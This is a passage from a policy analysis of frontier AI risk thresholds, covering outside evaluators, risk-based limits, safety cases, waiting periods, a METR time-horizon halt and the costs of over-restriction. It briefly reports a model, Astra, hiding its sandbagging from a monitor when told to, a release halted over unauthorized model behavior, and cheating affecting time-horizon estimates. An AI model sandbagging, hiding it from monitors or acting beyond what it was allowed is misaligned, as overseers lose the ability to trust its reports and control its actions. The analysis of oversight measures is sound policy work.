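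Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than most companies have. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture received "employee-like access". Such access makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but outside testers would have authority only if their findings set the model's rating even when the company disagreed.

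Amodei wants a law to provide some of that authority. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that government agencies or organizations they license would do the testing.

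For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements. They invited 379 experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that allowed for uncertainty, that outsiders could verify and that governments could enforce.

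They agreed much less about what a company should do once a model had crossed a threshold. Most thought it should disclose this, but there was no consensus on what else it should do. They were also divided on how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. Some participants doubted that thresholds were a good idea, although the survey did not ask this directly and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that they were.

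Giving an outside body authority means more people get access to dangerous models, and a slow agency can delay a harmless release. Without a published standard, its decisions can also be arbitrary, as critics said of the Trump administration's limits in June 2026. An independent body makes a threshold more credible only if companies can tell beforehand what result would cross it.

### Thresholds on estimated risk

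Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving a capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they decide which safety measures a plant needs.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 0.1% chance per year that a model causes a biological attack. Suppose also that ten people a year try to use the model for such an attack, and the safeguards stop nine of them. If the model raises the remaining person's chance of success by u, the yearly risk is about 10 × 0.1 × u, so u can be at most 0.1 percentage points. That figure defines the capability threshold. If the safeguards stopped 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the limit on u would rise to 1 percentage point.

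Working this way forces a company to decide, before it sees a test result, how much harm it would accept, which leaves less room for motivated reasoning. It helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers. The company also avoids committing to particular safeguards too early, since it can use any combination that keeps the risk below the limit.

The weakness of this approach is that the estimates can be very uncertain. If the number of would-be attackers could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the limit on u could be anywhere from 1 percentage point down to 0.01. Even with perfect estimates, somebody would have to decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how much to spend on safeguards, and how cautious to be about what remains unknown. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these choices. They want risk estimates to inform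 decisions but not automatically determine them.

Companies have done little of this work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' policies in 2025 and gave each less than 25% for defining the risk the company would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A rough calculation like the one above would at least show which assumptions matter most. In that calculation, the number of attackers and the quality of the safeguards affect the answer as much as the model's ability does.

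### Restriction until someone shows that the model is safe

Under an ordinary trigger, a developer releases a model unless a test shows a problem. The developer can instead keep the model restricted until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The model then stays restricted if tests are inconclusive.

Other industries call such an argument a safety case, a structured document that sets out the risks and the evidence that they are acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal for now. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

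A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain the ability, or that the model is unlikely to misuse it. As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they lack the ability, so developers have to rely more on evidence about safeguards and behavior. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Astra, for instance, successfully hid its sandbagging when told to, which weakens the argument that a monitor would notice misbehavior.

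Whoever writes the safety case will usually work for the company that wants to release the model. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that a company can publish a weak argument. The method therefore works best when an outsider can reject the case. The method also favors large companies, which can afford to assemble the evidence, and it delays the release of useful models along with dangerous ones.

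A waiting period is a simpler form of the same idea. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop others. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Safety research could begin as soon as the company approved the model for internal use.

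The wait applies regardless of test results, so neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging can prevent it. But it helps only if someone finds the problem before the wait ends. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its models nine days after the attack began, within the 14-day period. Anthropic probably took three to four months to discover its models' first breach, longer than even the 90-day period.

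### A halt at two months of human work

One proposal would replace OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement with a single number. Developers would halt when a model's 50% time horizon, a metric from METR, passed two months, meaning the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. A good researcher working without AI might need roughly two months to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. An independent body would decide when a model had reached the threshold.

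The proposal responds to real defects in OpenAI's threshold, which requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months". If that means six months, the field will have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition is met. OpenAI also has an earlier indicator, a research agent better than the best human scientists, but names no test for it. An outside organization does at least already calculate time horizons.

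METR may not be able to measure two months reliably. At about 167 working hours a month, two months is roughly 333 hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. It has since added longer tasks, but the human times for these are estimates. Measuring those times would be slow. If three people each attempted 30 two-month tasks, they would need 15 years of working time between them, and the tasks might be too easy for the models by the time they finished.

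METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain the date of a halt would be. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. If horizons double every four months, models would reach 333 hours in about 20 months from the lowest estimate, nine months from the middle one, and within about a month from the highest.

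Human working times add further error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If so, the true horizon for a measured two months could be anywhere from about four weeks to four and a half months. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

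The doubling time was much steadier than the horizon, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A trigger based on a sudden shortening of the doubling time might therefore be more reliable than one based on the horizon itself. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reexamined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.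 Nobody knows whether the pattern changes again between 16 hours and two months.

To allow for these errors, the proposal would need a safety margin. Dividing 333 hours by 2.3 for errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans, and by 2 for four months of growth before the halt took effect, gives a trigger of about 72 hours. METR's middle estimate for Sol was 71 hours. Of its other two estimates, one was far below the trigger and the other far above it, so METR could not have said in June whether developers should stop. The horizon would work better as one of several indicators, with a high reading leading to a closer investigation rather than an automatic halt.

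### The move away from fixed triggers

Company policies were vague even before the latest revisions. In the 2025 grading, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on all 65 criteria would have scored 54%. The graders took their criteria from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, and they assessed the companies' written commitments rather than their actions. Still, policies that score this low make it hard to know in advance what a company will do. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pauses in development.

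In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Such clauses keep a company from falling behind less careful rivals, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that companies that judge themselves against one another could lower their standards together.

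OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical levels. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November, and it rated GPT-6 Cyber under the existing levels that month.

Recent delays have depended on how models behave and how good their safeguards are. In September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Because the concern was the model's behavior, a capability score could not have justified that decision.

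In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model's training, which it will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also said it had paused the general release of some new models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the delay and the pause as separate measures, though some headlines merged them. Anthropic also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

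The companies made these decisions in response to dangers that a capability trigger misses, without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. But no published rule required the decisions, so outsiders could not have predicted them or judged whether the companies had kept a promise. Amodei's preferred law would restore a fixed condition in a different form, with regulators blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies use for research because it rewards them for building safer technology.

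### The cost of restricting too much

Every method of avoiding misses also restricts more models that would have done little harm, and the companies lose sales and time. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously object, though the shares may have risen for other reasons. OpenAI's leaders say their September halt came at "a real competitive cost", and that they could not tell whether other companies were being equally careful. If only the careful companies slow down, a less careful one may end up with the most capable model.

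Restrictions also harm defenders, who could use the same models to find and fix flaws. According to CNA, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped its researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI also reported 304 critical findings to the people who maintain Linux, with proposed fixes. These figures are the company's own, but they give an idea of what defenders lose without access.

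Restricting the model to a small group loses only part of this benefit. When vetted researchers fix a flaw in Linux or Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Those researchers are much less likely to examine software that a hospital or a water company wrote for itself. The organization's own staff may wait weeks for approval to use the model, or never apply.

A filter on requests can refuse many defenders for each criminal it stops. Suppose customers make a million requests for exploits, 1,000 of them from criminals. A filter that refuses 90% of all requests stops 900 criminal requests and 899,100 legitimate ones, or 999 legitimate requests for every criminal one. Some criminals can then turn to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. Vetting improves the ratio by exempting approved defenders from the filter, as OpenAI's Daybreak program shows, but it works only for people who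 know about the program and can prove who they are.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many attacks succeed because a defender could not get help from a restricted model. Victims may not know that the model would have found the flaw. A developer could measure part of this harm by sampling refused requests, checking how many came from legitimate defenders, and asking those defenders what they did instead. It could then compare the harm with the misuse that the restriction prevents, and loosen the restriction for the groups it harms most.
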